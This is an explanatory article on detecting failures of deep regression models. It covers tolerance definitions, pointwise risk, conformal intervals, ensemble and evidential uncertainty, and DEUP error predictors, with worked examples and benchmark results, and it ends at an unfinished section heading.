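# Failure detection for deep regression models: how inputs are sorted by risk and how far the detectors can be trusted

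## What counts as a failure when a model predicts a number?

Failure detection for regression means identifying, before the true answers are known, which of a model's numerical predictions are likely to be badly wrong. A regression model takes an input, such as a microscope image or a row of sensor readings, and returns a number, such as a cell count, the strength of a drug's binding to a protein, or a steering angle. A deep regression model does this with a neural network of many layers. It returns a number even for inputs very unlike its training data, and the number alone does not show whether the prediction is accurate. A failure detector scores or groups inputs by how wrong a given model is likely to be on them.

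Most work on detecting failures has concerned classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list and fail when the label is wrong. A predicted number, however, is nearly always off by some amount. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector that sorts inputs into four risk levels, calls failure in regression "highly subjective" because the acceptable error differs from one use to the next. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, counts a prediction as a failure if it misses the true value by more than a set tolerance. This tolerance is usually zero in classification, but in regression it has to be larger, and someone has to choose it.

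Whether an error counts as a failure depends on how the prediction is used and on the direction of the error. Suppose a model predicts that a concrete mix will reach a strength of 40 megapascals, but it reaches only 35. The error is harmless if the mix is for a garden path, where 35 is ample, but dangerous if it is for a column that needs 38. If the model had predicted 30, the error would have been just as large, but the builder would only have wasted cement. Absolute error, the most common measure, does not distinguish between overprediction and underprediction.

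Researchers who cannot ask a builder tend to set the tolerance by convention, for example as a percentage of the true value. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) counts a prediction as accurate if it lies within 2% of the true value, but adds that such thresholds need a justification from the application before anyone uses them as acceptance limits. For the concrete above, 2% allows an error of 0.7 megapascals. A percentage tolerance suits some quantities poorly because it allows almost no error when the true value is close to zero.

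The other convention is to define failure by a percentile of the model's own errors. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026), a comparison of networks that stand in for computationally demanding chemical simulations, treats errors above the 99th percentile as catastrophic. A second run with the 90th percentile led to the same broad conclusions about which detectors worked. This convention can be used without knowledge of the application, but it labels some errors as failures in every model, however accurate. On one of the chemistry datasets, the 99th-percentile error is a factor of about 5 between prediction and truth for the best of the four networks and more than 2,000 for the worst. The worst network's typical error is larger than the best network's 99th-percentile error.

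### Expected error at a single input

A tolerance still leaves the matter of luck. Two concrete specimens of the same recipe and the same age will break at different loads, so a model that sees only recipe and age can be right about one and wrong about the other. What a detector can hope to estimate is the average over such cases. The usual name for it is pointwise risk. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, which trains a second model to predict the errors of the first, write it as

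R(f, x) = E[ loss(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Here f is the model, x is the input, and Y is the true value, which may vary for the same x. The loss measures how bad an error is, for instance by its absolute size or its square, and E is the average over the values Y can take at x.

For squared loss the risk splits into two parts. Write μ(x) for the mean of the true values at x and σ²(x) for their variance. The error is then

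Y − f(x) = (Y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − f(x))

and its square has three terms: the square of the first bracket, the square of the second, and twice their product. Now average over Y. The first square becomes the variance σ²(x). The second does not involve Y and stays as it is. The product vanishes, because Y − μ(x) averages to zero. That leaves

R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

which is the noise variance plus the squared distance of the prediction from the true mean.

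If the true value for an input is 9 or 11 with equal chance, its mean is 10 and its variance is 1. A model that predicts 12 has a squared error of 9 or 1 with equal chance, so its average squared error, or risk, is 5. This is the variance of 1 plus 4, the square of the model's distance from the mean. The best possible predictor, called the Bayes predictor, would predict 10 and still have a risk of 1. Lahlou and colleagues call the remaining 4 the excess risk.

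The same example shows why a failure differs from a high risk. With a tolerance of 2, the model fails if the true value is 9 and passes if it is 11, although the input, prediction and risk are the same in both cases. A detector that receives only the input cannot distinguish these cases, so even a perfect one will flag some predictions that turn out to be within the tolerance.

The 1 in this example is aleatoric uncertainty, error that remains even for the best possible predictor because the target varies. The 4 is epistemic uncertainty, error that more data or a better model could remove. Lahlou and colleagues trace the epistemic part to two causes. The family of models may be unable to represent the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, or there may have been too little training data or computing time to find the best model in the family. If the risk at an input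 is mostly aleatoric, retraining is a waste of effort, and the remedy is to measure more about the input or accept the variation.

Researchers do not use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" consistently. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found epistemic uncertainty defined in terms of data density, information and variance, as though these were one quantity. They also warn against treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. Under squared loss, the natural measure of uncertainty is the variance of the model's own beliefs, which can be small even when those beliefs are wrong. Pointwise risk depends on the true distribution of outcomes as well as on the model.

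Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect, because more of the same data never fills a gap in what the training set covers. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example with two kinds of input, 0 and 1. Every training example is of kind 0, and its label is a coin flip. The label of kind 1 is fixed by a hidden bit. One example of kind 1 would reveal that bit, but a million more examples of kind 0 would reveal nothing about it. Even if one training example in ten thousand came from kind 1, a training set much smaller than ten thousand would be practically useless for learning the bit.

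### Where an input stands relative to the training data

Thiagarajan and colleagues sort such gaps into data regimes. An input is in-distribution if the training set could well have contained it. It is out-of-support if it comes from the same space of possible inputs as the training data, but from a part the training set does not cover. It is out-of-distribution if it comes from outside that space.

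Suppose a model predicts a power plant's output from the air temperature, at a site where temperatures run from −10 to 40 °C. The plant stood idle in mild weather, so the training records cover only −10 to 15 °C and 25 to 40 °C. A day at 30 °C is in-distribution, while a day at 20 °C, which falls in the gap, is out-of-support. If a new thermometer reports in kelvin, that 20 °C day becomes an input of 293, which is out-of-distribution. The line between out-of-support and out-of-distribution depends on how the input space is defined. A day at 45 °C could be either, and the training data are not enough to determine which.

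The gaps are harder to see with two features. Suppose the model also takes humidity as an input, and the training set contains only hot, dry days and cool, damp ones. A hot, damp day is out-of-support even though the training set includes many hot days and many damp ones. Checking each feature separately against its range in the training data will not flag this input.

An input's data regime describes where it lies relative to the training data. It doesn't determine the risk level, which describes how wrong the model is likely to be on that input. Risk can be high inside the training data wherever the target is noisy or jumps between neighbouring inputs, and a model can do well outside the data if the trend it learned happens to continue. The PAGER paper can confuse readers on this point because it also uses "ID", short for in-distribution, as the name of its lowest risk level.

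Measurements show that knowing only that an input is out-of-support tells an engineer very little about the size of the error. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. In one dataset, the models learned the heating load of buildings with up to 25% glazing and then had to predict it at 40%. The observed average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. An ensemble of neural networks, which continued the upward trend, predicted 24.5. Two methods built on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, because a tree returns a constant beyond its last split. Their average errors on the same out-of-support inputs differed almost threefold. The datasets differed far more. When the test inputs moved wholly outside the training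 range, the typical error grew 1.4-fold for a power plant in hot weather and 70-fold for the drag on a yacht's hull at high speed.

Data regimes describe single inputs, and the corresponding idea for whole datasets is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It has two main forms. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between input and target stays the same. Lawal and colleagues built an extreme case by training models on concrete specimens up to 28 days old and having them predict the strength of older ones. The way concrete hardens had not changed, but the training data contained no specimens of that age.

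In concept shift, the relation between input and target changes, so the same input now goes with a different target. Lawal and colleagues give the example of a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. The models learned to convert its readings into carbon monoxide levels using data from before December 2004, and were then applied to readings from the winter. At most 1.6% of the later readings lay outside the earlier range on any single feature, but cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading corresponded to. A detector that only compares new inputs with old ones has little evidence of such a shift.

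### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

A model can report a range instead of a single number. A 95% prediction interval is meant to contain the true value 95 times in 100, and the share of true values that fall inside their intervals is called the interval coverage. High coverage alone is not enough, because an interval from minus to plus infinity contains every value. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, one statistical model covered every point in a dataset on ship engines, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of the target.

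Split conformal prediction is a way to add intervals with a guaranteed coverage to any regression model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, lay it out along these lines:

1. Hold some labelled examples back from training. These are the calibration data.
2. Run the trained model on them, sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest, and take a high quantile. With m examples and a target coverage of 1 − α, this is the error at rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
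3. For each new input, add that error to the prediction and subtract it, which gives the two ends of the interval.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the rank is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 3.2, a prediction of 40 becomes an interval from 36.8 to 43.2. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) reports that the procedure takes about as much computation as fitting the model once.

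The guarantee follows from ranking the errors from smallest to largest. If nothing sets the new example apart from the 99 calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the smallest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the intervals will be wide.

The condition that nothing sets the new example apart is called exchangeability. It means that the probability of seeing a given set of examples does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. Distribution shift generally breaks it, even when no new kind of input appears. Tibshirani and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise to compare an ordinary test set with one in which they had drawn certain inputs from the same data more often than others. Over 5,000 repetitions, intervals with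 a target of 90% covered 90.2% of the ordinary test points and 82.2% of the shifted ones.

Out-of-support inputs reduce coverage more. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, split conformal intervals with a 95% target covered 96% of true values on average without shift and 48% under the hardest shifts. On the heavily glazed buildings, they covered 3%. Exchangeability can also fail without a deliberate shift. On jet engine data, when the researchers calibrated on whole engines that the model had never seen, the intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they calibrated on single readings from engines that also appeared in the training data, coverage on new engines fell to 90%, because the model's errors on familiar engines were too small to represent its errors on new ones.

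Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over all inputs. Intervals with 90% coverage could always contain the true value for nine tenths of the inputs and never contain it for the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage at each input without assumptions about the data. The basic version also gives every input the same width, plus or minus 3.2 in the example, so the width doesn't show which inputs are risky. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that widens the interval where an estimate of the noise is large, but it requires a good estimate of where the model is likely to err, which is what a failure detector has to provide.

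### The score and the cut-off

A detector's output has two parts, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe as a confidence score and a rejection threshold. The score is a number for each input. Ideally it would be the distance between the prediction and the truth, but nobody has the truth at that moment, so the detector must estimate it from something else: the model's own uncertainty, its past errors, or the look of the input. The cut-off turns the score into a decision to use the prediction or to set it aside. The builder of the garden path and the builder of the column could share one model and one score and differ only in where they put the cut-off. (Some detectors, PAGER among them, use several cut-offs and return a risk level instead of a plain yes or no.)

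If a score puts inputs in the wrong order, moving the cut-off only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* (2026) calls a miss, where an object has a low predicted difficulty but a large error, a "silent failure". It calls an object with a high predicted difficulty but a small error a "false alarm".

How serious each mistake is depends on what happens after an alarm. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), where much of the work on PAGER took place, describes a physics simulation in which a neural network replaces part of the calculation at each time step. When the detector raises an alarm, the program runs the full physics code for that step. A false alarm therefore wastes some computing time, while a miss passes a wrong number on to the steps that follow.

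## Why is a model's own uncertainty not enough?

Many failure detectors give an input a higher score when the model predicts a wider range of values for it. This score needs no extra labels, and it often ranks inputs roughly by risk. But several networks can give the same wrong answer, and then the score is low even though the error is large.

### Networks that predict a spread

The simplest change to an ordinary network is a second output. Besides the prediction m(x), the network returns a variance s²(x), and together they describe a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, for the target. Training minimises the average over all examples of

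½ ln s²(x) + (y − m(x))² / (2 s²(x))

The second term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the first keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a fixed prediction, the average is smallest when s²(x) equals the mean squared error at x, which is the pointwise risk under squared loss. In the earlier example, the risk is 5, so the best variance output is also 5, although the noise variance is only 1.

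In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) follow the usual convention of treating the learned variance s²(x) as aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that this label is partly wrong for a biased model, because the variance also absorbs the model's systematic error. This makes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty harder to separate, but it helps a failure detector, which needs their total. This benefit doesn't extend to regions without training examples, where no term of the loss determines s²(x). A network that overfits its training examples will also learn a variance that is too small for new ones.

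Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of an interval, without assuming a bell curve. For a 90% interval, these are the values below which 5% and 95% of the targets fall. For the upper end, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the true value lies above the output and 0.05 for each unit by which it lies below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of the true values lie above. Gustafsson and colleagues use the middle of the interval as the prediction and its width as the uncertainty. The width reflects variation in the target, and like s²(x), it is unconstrained where there is no training data.

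### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. If each of M networks returns a mean mᵢ(x) and a variance sᵢ²(x), the combined mean and variance are

m̄(x) = (1/M) Σ mᵢ(x)

s²(x) = (1/M) Σ sᵢ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (mᵢ(x) − m̄(x))²

The first part of an ensemble's variance is the average of its members' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the spread of their predictions, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If three networks predict 9, 12 and 15 with variances of 1, 2 and 3, the ensemble predicts 12. The average variance is 2 and the spread is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, so the total variance is 8. Many ensembles have members that don't output variances, so they use only the spread.

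Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times and takes the variance of the results. This avoids training several networks, but every prediction requires many passes.

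With so few samples, the estimate of the spread is uncertain. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) give the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from S independent Gaussian samples as about 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 16% for their 20 dropout passes and 35% for their ensemble of five. They also note that neither method compares a new input with the training data. The spread grows on unfamiliar inputs only if the predictions from the networks or passes happen to diverge there.

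### Deep evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) aims to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one pass through one network. For each input the network returns four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, and the other three give

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / ((α − 1) ν)

One can think of ν as the number of imaginary measurements behind the predicted mean. The epistemic variance is then the noise variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has 1/ν the variance of a single measurement.

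The data cannot determine ν. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) starts from the target distribution implied by the four numbers, a Student's t-distribution with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). For a given α, the fit to the data depends on ν and β only through this width. With α = 2, one network might return ν = 3 and β = 1.5, and another ν = 1/3 and β = 0.5. Both have a squared width of 1 and a total variance of 2, so they fit any dataset equally well. But the first splits the total variance into 1.5 aleatoric and 0.5 epistemic, while the second reverses these amounts.

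In practice, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is set by a penalty in the training loss, which pushes ν down where errors are large. Meinert and colleagues found that errors in the first rounds of training largely determine how small ν becomes, so the epistemic estimate mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. They trained 50 networks on values of x³ with added noise of standard deviation 3, for x between −4 and 4. The aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3, though the epistemic estimate did rise outside the training range, as it should. They concluded that the method is a heuristic and that only the relative values of its estimates are meaningful.

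Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for a wider family of evidential methods in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic estimate does not vanish even with infinite data, although the methods can still do well on practical tasks.

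*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports better results in a physics test with a variant that drops the penalty and sets ν equal to 2α, so that only one set of parameters produces a given t-distribution. The variant was about as precise as an ensemble whose training pushes its members apart, and its uncertainties were well calibrated.

Relative uncertainty values may be enough for a failure detector to rank one network's inputs by risk. But a cut-off chosen for one evidential network may not suit another, even if both are trained on the same data.

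### Agreement on a wrong answer

The main weakness of a model's own uncertainty is that it can be low where the model's error is large. Thiagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable. Their target is x², except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it is 20 lower. Suppose the training set contains no examples from that interval. A smooth curve through the points on either side passes close to 6.25 at x = 2.5, where the true value is −13.75. If five networks predict 6.10, 6.20, 6.25, 6.30 and 6.40, their standard deviation is 0.1 and the error of their mean is 20. In the experiment that Thiagarajan and colleagues plot, uncertainty was low for inputs between 2.2 and 2.7 even though the predictions there were far from the true function.

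The spread of an ensemble is calculated from its members' predictions and their mean, without the true value. If every member's prediction rose by 20, the spread would stay the same.

No score that depends only on the training data, the model and the input can show whether the prediction at x = 2.5 is wrong, because the training set would be identical if the target were x² everywhere. An alarm there would be correct for the function with the drop but false for the plain parabola. A detector can still detect that 2.5 lies in a gap in the training data, but it needs a measurement other than the spread to do so.

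Networks in an ensemble tend to agree because they share a design, a training procedure and a dataset. To measure how much variation an ensemble misses as a result, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets for an artificial problem with one input and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of 10 trained on one dataset. Training each member of the ordinary ensemble on a random resample of the data did not eliminate the difference.

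The same problem had a region where the target oscillated steeply with almost no noise. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, kept the ensemble from following the oscillations. All its members were wrong in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. The aleatoric estimate rose instead, despite the low noise. A detector using only the spread of the ensemble's predictions would have missed these errors, while one using the total variance would have had some chance of catching them. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

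*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, accepts that an ensemble from too simple a model family counts its own misfit as aleatoric uncertainty, but argues that this inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues grant this for the error that comes from the family's limits, but object that the bias from regularisation and finite data remains in flexible networks. The step function also counts against *JUCAL*'s argument, because a large network could easily represent the drop, but nothing would lead it to predict one.

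Graph neural networks predict properties of connected things, such as roads or the atoms of a molecule, by passing information along the connections. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found that independently trained graph neural networks converge to very similar predictions, which they link to the way the networks smooth values across neighbours. In one test, an ensemble of five networks predicted traffic speeds on a road network with a typical error of 13.6, against 16.4 for a baseline that gave every road the same mean and variance. Yet the ensemble scored far worse than the baseline on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes spiked at locations whose speeds were in the training data.

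The size of the disagreement can also depend on choices unrelated to the data. Young shows that, in a simplified setting where the networks fit their training data exactly, the variance among their predictions scales with the square of the size of the random starting weights. Doubling those weights would quadruple the variance even with the same data. In that setting the factor is the same for every input, so the ranking of inputs would not change, but a cut-off on the variance would need to be reset.

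### When the true function is outside the model family

Bayesian methods can also be confidently wrong, for a different reason. A Bayesian model starts with a range of possible functions, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and uses the remaining variation, the posterior variance, as its epistemic uncertainty. If the range does not include the true function, the model is misspecified, and more data only concentrate the weight on the best of the wrong functions. For example, suppose a straight line is fitted to y = x², with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. As examples accumulate, the line approaches y = x − 1/6 and its posterior variance shrinks to zero, even though it predicts −1/6 instead of 0 at x = 0.

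Lahlou and colleagues give an example with a Gaussian process, a model that treats the outputs at nearby inputs as correlated. They fitted it to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the true function was much more than one standard deviation from the prediction. They then added five points and fitted a second Gaussian process, whose standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. They warn that underestimating uncertainty in this way can lead to confidently wrong decisions.

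A simplified calculation shows where such confidence can come from. For a common type of Gaussian process with a starting variance of 1 and one noise-free training point x₁, the posterior variance at x is

v(x) = 1 − exp( −(x − x₁)² / ℓ² )

The variance formula does not include the target's value at x₁. It depends on the length scale ℓ, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar outputs. In the middle of the gap, half a unit from the nearest edge, the variance is 0.63 if ℓ is 0.5 but only 0.01 if ℓ is 5. Software usually chooses ℓ to fit the training data, so if the function is smooth where there are data but uneven in the gap, ℓ will be too long and the variance too small.

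Neural networks can represent almost any function, but Lahlou and colleagues argue that these networks are misspecified in practice, because early stopping, regularisation and limited computing time prevent them from learning many functions. Their remedy trains a second model on the first model's errors, so it uses the true values.

The opposite mistake is a large spread around an accurate prediction. If four networks extrapolate to 90, 95, 105 and 110 and the true value is 100, their standard deviation is about 8, but their mean is exactly right. A detector that relies on the spread would raise a false alarm.

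### How well uncertainty ranks errors

The estimates can still be useful. Ensembles only require repeated training, with no new theory or labels beyond the training set, and Gustafsson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other methods had struggled to beat them in practice. For a detector, the uncertainty also only has to rise and fall with the error, not equal it. The usual test is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the inputs by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

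Tangsali and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA used the company's own software to run such a test on networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. The networks learned to predict air pressure and friction at points on the surface of fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The researchers then tested them on new fastbacks and on estate cars, which were absent from the training data. One of the three methods replaced the network's last layer with Gaussian processes and added a learned variance for the remaining errors.

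| Uncertainty score | Rank correlation with error, fastbacks | Rank correlation with error, estates | Growth in pressure error, fastbacks to estates | Growth in pressure uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total | 0.73 | 0.71 | 24% | 4% |
| Gaussian process, epistemic part | 0.61 | 0.61 | 24% | 4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.57 | 18% | 3% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.55 | 0.56 | 35% | 11% |

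All the scores ranked errors usefully, and equally well on the unfamiliar cars. The Gaussian process's total score did better than its epistemic part alone. These simulations contain no random noise, since the same car always gives the same result, so the learned variance must describe the network's own errors. A detector that discarded it as "aleatoric" would lose information.

The magnitudes were much less reliable. Even on fastbacks, the researchers had to multiply the ensemble's standard deviations by 2.6 to 3.4 and dropout's by 3.6 to 5.0 to match the actual errors. Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, but it cannot correct the mismatch in the last two columns, where uncertainty grew much less than error. A cut-off set on fastbacks would therefore let larger errors through on estates.

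Rankings were similar on a second dataset, where the networks predicted the flow around aircraft wing sections at angles below and above the training range. The rank correlations were 0.63 for dropout and 0.68 for the Gaussian process. *FFR* (2026) reports weaker results on four synthetic tasks, with averages of 0.33 for dropout and 0.30 for an ensemble of five snapshots. The paper proposes its own method, which scored 0.59. Snapshots usually come from a single training run, so they take less computation than independently trained networks but may differ less from one another.

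The correlations in the table compare points on the same car, but an engineer deciding which cars to send back to the full simulation needs a ranking of whole cars. Tangsali and colleagues describe the benefit of uncertainty scores for that purpose as modest. They also tested whether uncertainty about a car's drag, the single number a designer may care about most, correlated with the error in predicted drag, but the relationship was too inconsistent to rank the methods. One reason they give is that the predictions can share a bias. If a network underestimates every car's drag by the same amount, no uncertainty score that varies from car to car can rank that part of the error.

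## Can past errors show where a model will fail next?

Labelled examples held out of training show how wrong the model is on each of them. For a network that predicts the drag of cars, a few cars with known drag can reveal a bias that its uncertainty scores miss. A detector can also learn from these errors. One approach trains a second model to predict the size of the error at each input. Another searches for short, readable rules that pick out inputs with unusually small or large errors. Both depend on where the labelled examples come from, because errors in one region of the input space may be a poor guide to errors in another.

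### A second model that predicts the error

DEUP stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. For a fixed training set, Lahlou and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Train the main model f on the training set.
2. Apply f to a separate set of labelled examples and record the loss on each one, for instance the squared error.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor e(f, x), to predict these losses from the inputs.
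4. Subtract a(x), an estimate of the noise at x, from the predicted loss.

The result is

u(f, x) = e(f, x) − a(x)

The error predictor learns to predict the main model's losses by minimizing squared loss, which is smallest when each prediction equals the average of its targets. With enough data, e(f, x) therefore approaches the pointwise risk. For the earlier input, where the true value is 9 or 11 and the model predicts 12, e(f, x) should be near 5 and u(f, x) should be near the excess risk of 4. An ensemble whose members all predicted 12 would have zero spread at that input.

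A failure detector needs the total risk, so it can use e(f, x) without the subtraction. The difference u(f, x) is more useful for deciding where to collect more data. In failure detection, the uncertainty should match the risk of one particular predictor instead of an average over many possible ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that DEUP's definition suits such cases.

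The main model must not have been trained on the examples in step 2. A flexible network can fit its training examples almost exactly, so an error predictor trained on those errors would predict tiny errors everywhere. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, measured the effect on 69 regression datasets, using boosted trees and other models that are not deep networks. They let each model decline some inputs and compared its mean squared error on the rest with its error on all of them. When boosted trees answered half the inputs, an error predictor trained on training errors reduced the mean squared error by 10.8%. The best method, which refits the model to many random resamples of the training data and uses the variance of the resulting error estimates, reduced it by 45.6%. Part of the gap arises because methods got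 no credit on datasets where they answered far fewer inputs than their target. With linear regression, which overfits much less, the error predictor trained on training errors ranked first, though its lead was not statistically significant.

Pugnana and colleagues also trained an error predictor on cross-validated errors, where each example's error comes from a model that did not train on it. The resampling method still did significantly better with boosted trees, and the two were indistinguishable with random forests. Learning from held-out errors therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking than an uncertainty score.

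### Estimating the noise

The method for obtaining a(x) depends on the data. If the target has no noise, as in a deterministic simulation, a(x) is zero. If the same input can be measured several times, the variance of those measurements estimates a(x). For two measurements y₁ and y₂, the estimate is ½(y₁ − y₂)². In the example with true values of 9 and 11, two measurements agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ by 2 the other half, giving an estimate of 2. The average estimate is 1, which is the correct variance. A third model can then learn to predict these estimates from the inputs.

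Many datasets contain only one measurement per input, with no way to collect another. In that case, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and treat e(f, x) as a cautious estimate of epistemic uncertainty, meaning one that is too high. This preserves the ranking if the noise is about the same everywhere, but can change it otherwise. Suppose one region has a noise variance of 25 and no excess risk, while another has a noise variance of 1 and an excess risk of 9. Their total risks are 25 and 10, so e(f, x) ranks the noisy region higher, although only the other region would benefit from more data.

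A poor noise estimate can also make u(f, x) negative, which makes no sense for an excess risk. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tests a version of DEUP whose noise estimate is a constant, the main model's mean squared error. u(f, x) is then negative wherever the predicted risk is below that constant. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), which applies DEUP to a model that ranks stocks, replaces negative values with zero. Subtracting a constant does not change how inputs are ranked by risk, but replacing negative values with zero leaves all those inputs tied.

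### Why the error predictor also receives density and variance

Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP largely for models that keep acquiring data. Retraining such a model on a new example usually shrinks the error there, so a recorded error soon goes out of date. The error predictor therefore receives information about the training set as well as the input x, including the estimated density of training data around x and the variance at x according to a Gaussian process or an ensemble. Both change as the training set grows, so an old error remains a valid example of the error at a given density and variance.

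These features are optional when the training set is fixed, but they can help the error predictor generalise. A predictor that receives only x can learn that errors are large near particular held-out examples. If it also receives the density of training data near x, it can learn that errors are large where training data are sparse, and apply this to a sparse region from which it has no examples.

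In the clearest test of the features, the researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of ten kinds of object and scored unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. An error predictor using only the image reached a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual loss. With density and variance instead, it reached 0.42. The variance score alone, without an error predictor, reached 0.38, so learning from errors added about 0.04. Adding the image to density and variance lowered the correlation to 0.38. In a separate optimisation task with only 20 starting points, the error predictor overfitted when it was given the input itself. The researchers left open which features are best and noted that including the input helps in some tasks and hurts in others.

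### A test on drug combinations

Lahlou and colleagues tested DEUP for regression on 1,385 pairs of cancer drugs. The target was a score for each pair's joint effect on one cancer cell line. The inputs described each drug's chemical structure and its effect on gene activity. The researchers used 40% of the pairs for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing.

This version of DEUP departs from the four steps above. A single network returned both the prediction and the expected size of its error. The researchers split the training pairs into two halves, then trained both outputs on one half and only the error output on the other. On that second half, the error output learned from errors that the prediction output had no chance to reduce. An additional input marked which half each pair came from. The network received no density or variance features. The researchers did not subtract any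 noise, so the network's scores estimate the total error.

| Method | Correlation with absolute error | Highest attainable correlation | True values inside 68% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 0.47 | 0.63 | 36% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.30 | 0.59 | 11% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 0.56 | 11% |
| Gaussian process on network features | 0.12 | 0.15 | 15% |

Even perfect scores could not reach a correlation of 1, because the actual error at each input is partly random. The researchers estimated the highest correlation each method could reach, its ceiling, by drawing random errors with exactly the spread the method predicted. DEUP reached 75% of its ceiling and the ensemble reached 50%. The Gaussian process reached 80%, but its ceiling was very low because it gave almost every pair the same uncertainty, and the 80% figure varied widely between runs.

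DEUP ranked the errors best, but the baselines were weak because the ensemble had only three members and dropout used only three passes, fewer than is usual for either method. DEUP's intervals were about four times as wide as the ensemble's but still contained only about half as many true values as they should have. The experiment tests new combinations but doesn't test a new kind of data, since all the test pairs came from the same dataset and cell line as the training pairs.

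### If errors are predictable, why not correct them?

If an error predictor works well, the main model may have had room for improvement. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study this for binary classification in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*. If a classifier gives an event probability p, the expected squared loss under that probability is p(1 − p), or 0.09 for p = 0.9. Suppose the event occurs only 60% of the time in some group of inputs with this prediction. The average loss there is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. An error predictor that returns 0.33 for the group has found inputs for which 0.9 is too high. Changing the prediction to 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.24.

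Gollakota and colleagues prove that any error predictor that beats a classifier's own estimate of its errors identifies groups on which the classifier's probabilities are wrong, and that finding such groups yields a better error predictor. An error predictor should therefore add little to a well-trained classifier unless the predictor has extra information. For example, a hospital that uses someone else's X-ray classifier may have medical histories that the classifier's developers lacked.

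The proof does not cover regression, and only part of the argument carries over. A network that returns a single number gives no estimate of its own loss that an error predictor could improve on. A large predicted error may also come from noise, which no correction to the prediction would remove. But if the held-out errors in a region mostly have the same sign, the model is biased there, and shifting its predictions would reduce the errors.

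### Rules for where a model works

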